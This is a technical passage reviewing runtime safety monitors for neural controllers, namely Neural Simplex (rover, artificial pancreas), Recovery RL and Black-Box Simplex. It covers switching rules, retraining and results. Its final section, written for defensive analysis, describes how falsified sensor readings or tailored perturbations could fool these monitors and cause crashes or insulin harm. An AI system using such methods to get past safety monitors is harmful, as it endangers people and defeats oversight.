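One test system is a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres to stop. It also has to stay at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and a further 0.01 metres is added to allow for gaps between its distance sensors. At full speed, the safe controller therefore takes over if the next action would bring the smallest sensor reading below 0.41 metres.

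The neural controller gets control back only when the smallest reading is at least 0.81 metres. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed. This margin prevents another takeover for at least the next four steps, so the rule combines hysteresis with a short minimum dwell time.

Phan and colleagues also describe a more general return rule, which simulates the neural controller for several steps and returns control to it only if the monitor would not intervene. They found that the exact settings made little difference. The choice of return rule does not affect safety, because the monitor checks every action. Chattering could delay the rover but not make it crash, as long as the model and sensor readings are accurate.

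#### Learning while another controller acts

While the safe controller drives, the neural controller runs in shadow mode, meaning that the program simulates the result of its action at each step without carrying it out. An action that would have triggered a takeover incurs a large penalty, −20,000 for the rover, whereas reaching the target earns 10,000. The neural controller never trains on the safe controller's actions.

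An experiment by Phan and colleagues with a simulated pendulum supports this choice. They trained some policies by replacing each unsafe action with the safe controller's action and learning from the replacement. All 1,000 test runs with these policies ended in an unsafe action. Policies that learned from penalties for their own unsafe actions completed all 1,000 runs without an unsafe action. This held for two learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. A policy that learns only from corrected actions has no examples of the mistakes it needs to avoid.

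Phan and colleagues then ran the whole rover system from 10,000 random starting positions. The safe controller took over in 456 of these runs and acted for 70,974 steps in total, about 156 per affected run. That is roughly the length of a normal complete run, so a takeover could delay the rover considerably.

The neural controller also received one retraining update at each of those steps. The table shows how it performed without the monitor's protection at several stages of retraining. Each column covers the same 1,000 starting positions.

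| Outcome | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Continuing the original training for 3 million more samples helped much less than these 71,000 updates. Retraining concentrates on situations that the controller meets and handles badly. But the retrained controller chose an unsafe action in 8 runs, so it still needed the monitor to operate safely. The obstacles also stayed in the same places during training and testing.

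The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its safe controller turns off the insulin pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the neural controller, and the safe one had to intervene in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600. Tested alone, the original neural controller chose an unsafe action in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none, while the average return rose from 824 to 2,402. The paper reports only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 interventions if every step under the safe controller triggers an update.

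### Recovery RL

The rover's monitor relies on a known braking distance and a model of the rover's motion. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) replaces both with a learned risk estimate. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action is too high. Both policies are learned, so this design is closer than the rover's to an agent with nominal and adversary-aware sub-policies.

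A network called the safety critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, such as hitting a wall:

$$Q_{risk}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_{risk}^{\,k}\,c_{t+k}\Big]$$

Here c is 1 if a violation occurs at that step and 0 otherwise, and an episode ends at its first violation. The recovery policy acts whenever the proposed action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold. With a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, a collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a risk of 0.8⁵ = 0.33, which triggers the recovery policy. If the collision is six steps away, the risk is 0.26 and the task policy keeps control.

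The selector applies the same threshold in both directions at every step, so it has no hysteresis and can chatter near the threshold. The set of states that trigger a switch can also change during training, because the critic estimates the risk for the combined agent. As the recovery policy improves, the estimates fall and the task policy keeps control in states where the recovery policy would once have taken over.

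#### Learning from dangerous examples

Before training on the task, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded steps, including violations. For most of the tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced these examples by steering the agent into nearby obstacles. All the networks then continue learning during the task.

When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy's training record pairs the action the task policy proposed with the outcome of the recovery action. The task policy therefore learns what its dangerous proposals lead to in the combined system. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. Phan and colleagues do not need this relabelling because they can simulate the outcome of the proposed action.

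Skipping the initial training on recorded data greatly reduced performance in a task where a robot arm had to remove a block without toppling others. Stopping the updates to the critic and recovery policy during the task reduced it much less, so a defence might be able to freeze both after the initial training, provided that the training examples resemble the real attack. The agent normally received 20,000 recorded steps in this task but did well with only 1,000.

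#### Comparison with single policies

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that train one policy for both reward and safety. Their main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each. An agent with 100 successes scores 10.1 (101/10) if it has 9 violations and 1.01 if it has 99.

Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. The single policies often completed about as many tasks but with many more violations. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL scored three times as high as the next best method, although each method had only three runs.

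This is better evidence for separate policies than most comparisons in the field, because four of the five competing methods used the same safety critic with the same initial training. One of them also rejected actions above the same risk threshold, so filtering alone does not explain Recovery RL's lead.

The quality of the recovery policy also mattered. In the block tasks, a version that planned with a learned model of the environment clearly beat the earlier methods, but one without a model did much worse. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. So the selector had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not avert the violation.

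Thananjeyan and colleagues offer no formal safety guarantee and leave that to future work. A learned critic may assign a low risk estimate to an unfamiliar danger.

### Checking a neural fallback during operation

Phan and colleagues' guarantee depends on a simple safe controller that engineers can verify in advance. An adversary-aware neural sub-policy would usually not qualify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this advance verification. In one case study, neural controllers provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The method uses no information about the internals of either controller, so it could in principle supervise two learned sub-policies.

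*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still relies on a verified safe controller when the learned one can no longer continue. It describes switching based on real-time reachability, which calculates how the system could behave in the near future, within the computing time available. The safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the learned one, so it can be much simpler. However, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system. A new drone or robot would need its own safety analysis, even if its learned policy came from a standard algorithm.

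### When the monitor reads false observations

Neither Phan and colleagues nor Thananjeyan and colleagues tested their switches with falsified observations. The guarantee in *Neural Simplex Architecture* assumes that the controllers have access to the system's full state. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing a partly hidden state is error-prone, but they don't consider deliberate errors.

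The guarantee could fail if an attacker added 0.3 metres to each of the rover's distance readings. The monitor would let a rover at full speed continue until the reading was 0.41 metres, when the obstacle was only 0.11 metres away. The rover needs 0.2 metres to stop, so it would crash.

If the designer knows that the attacker cannot add more than 0.3 metres, raising both thresholds by that amount restores the margin. At full speed, the safe controller would then take over at 0.71 metres and hand back control at 1.11 metres. The sensors' 2-metre range allows this, though the rover would have to avoid narrower gaps. No practical margin would protect a rover from an attacker who can report any distance.

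False readings can also trigger the safe controller when there is no danger. If the attacker makes the obstacles seem closer, the rover may keep stopping and choosing new directions without reaching its target. In the artificial pancreas, a false low reading of blood sugar would make the monitor turn off the insulin pump, and the patient's real blood sugar could rise dangerously. The monitor would not detect this because its safety condition covers only low blood sugar. A false high reading could make the monitor approve an excessive dose, which the safe controller cannot take back.

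Retraining adds another risk because it starts from the false state. If false obstacles appeared repeatedly, retraining would penalise the neural controller for safe actions, and the controller could learn to avoid good routes and keep avoiding them after the attack had ended. An unprotected retraining module would therefore have the problem that MLAH's separate sub-policies are meant to solve.

Recovery RL may be more vulnerable than the rover to small changes in its input. The rover's rule is a simple formula, so a one-centimetre error in the reading shifts the result by one centimetre. The safety critic is a neural network, and a small perturbation tailored to its weights might lower its risk estimate below the threshold. In the image-based tasks, the critic and both policies depend on the same camera image, so one false image could make the task policy act wrongly, keep the selector from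 detecting the danger, and misdirect the recovery policy if the selector did switch. If the critic had a separate sensor, the attacker would have to falsify two sources consistently.
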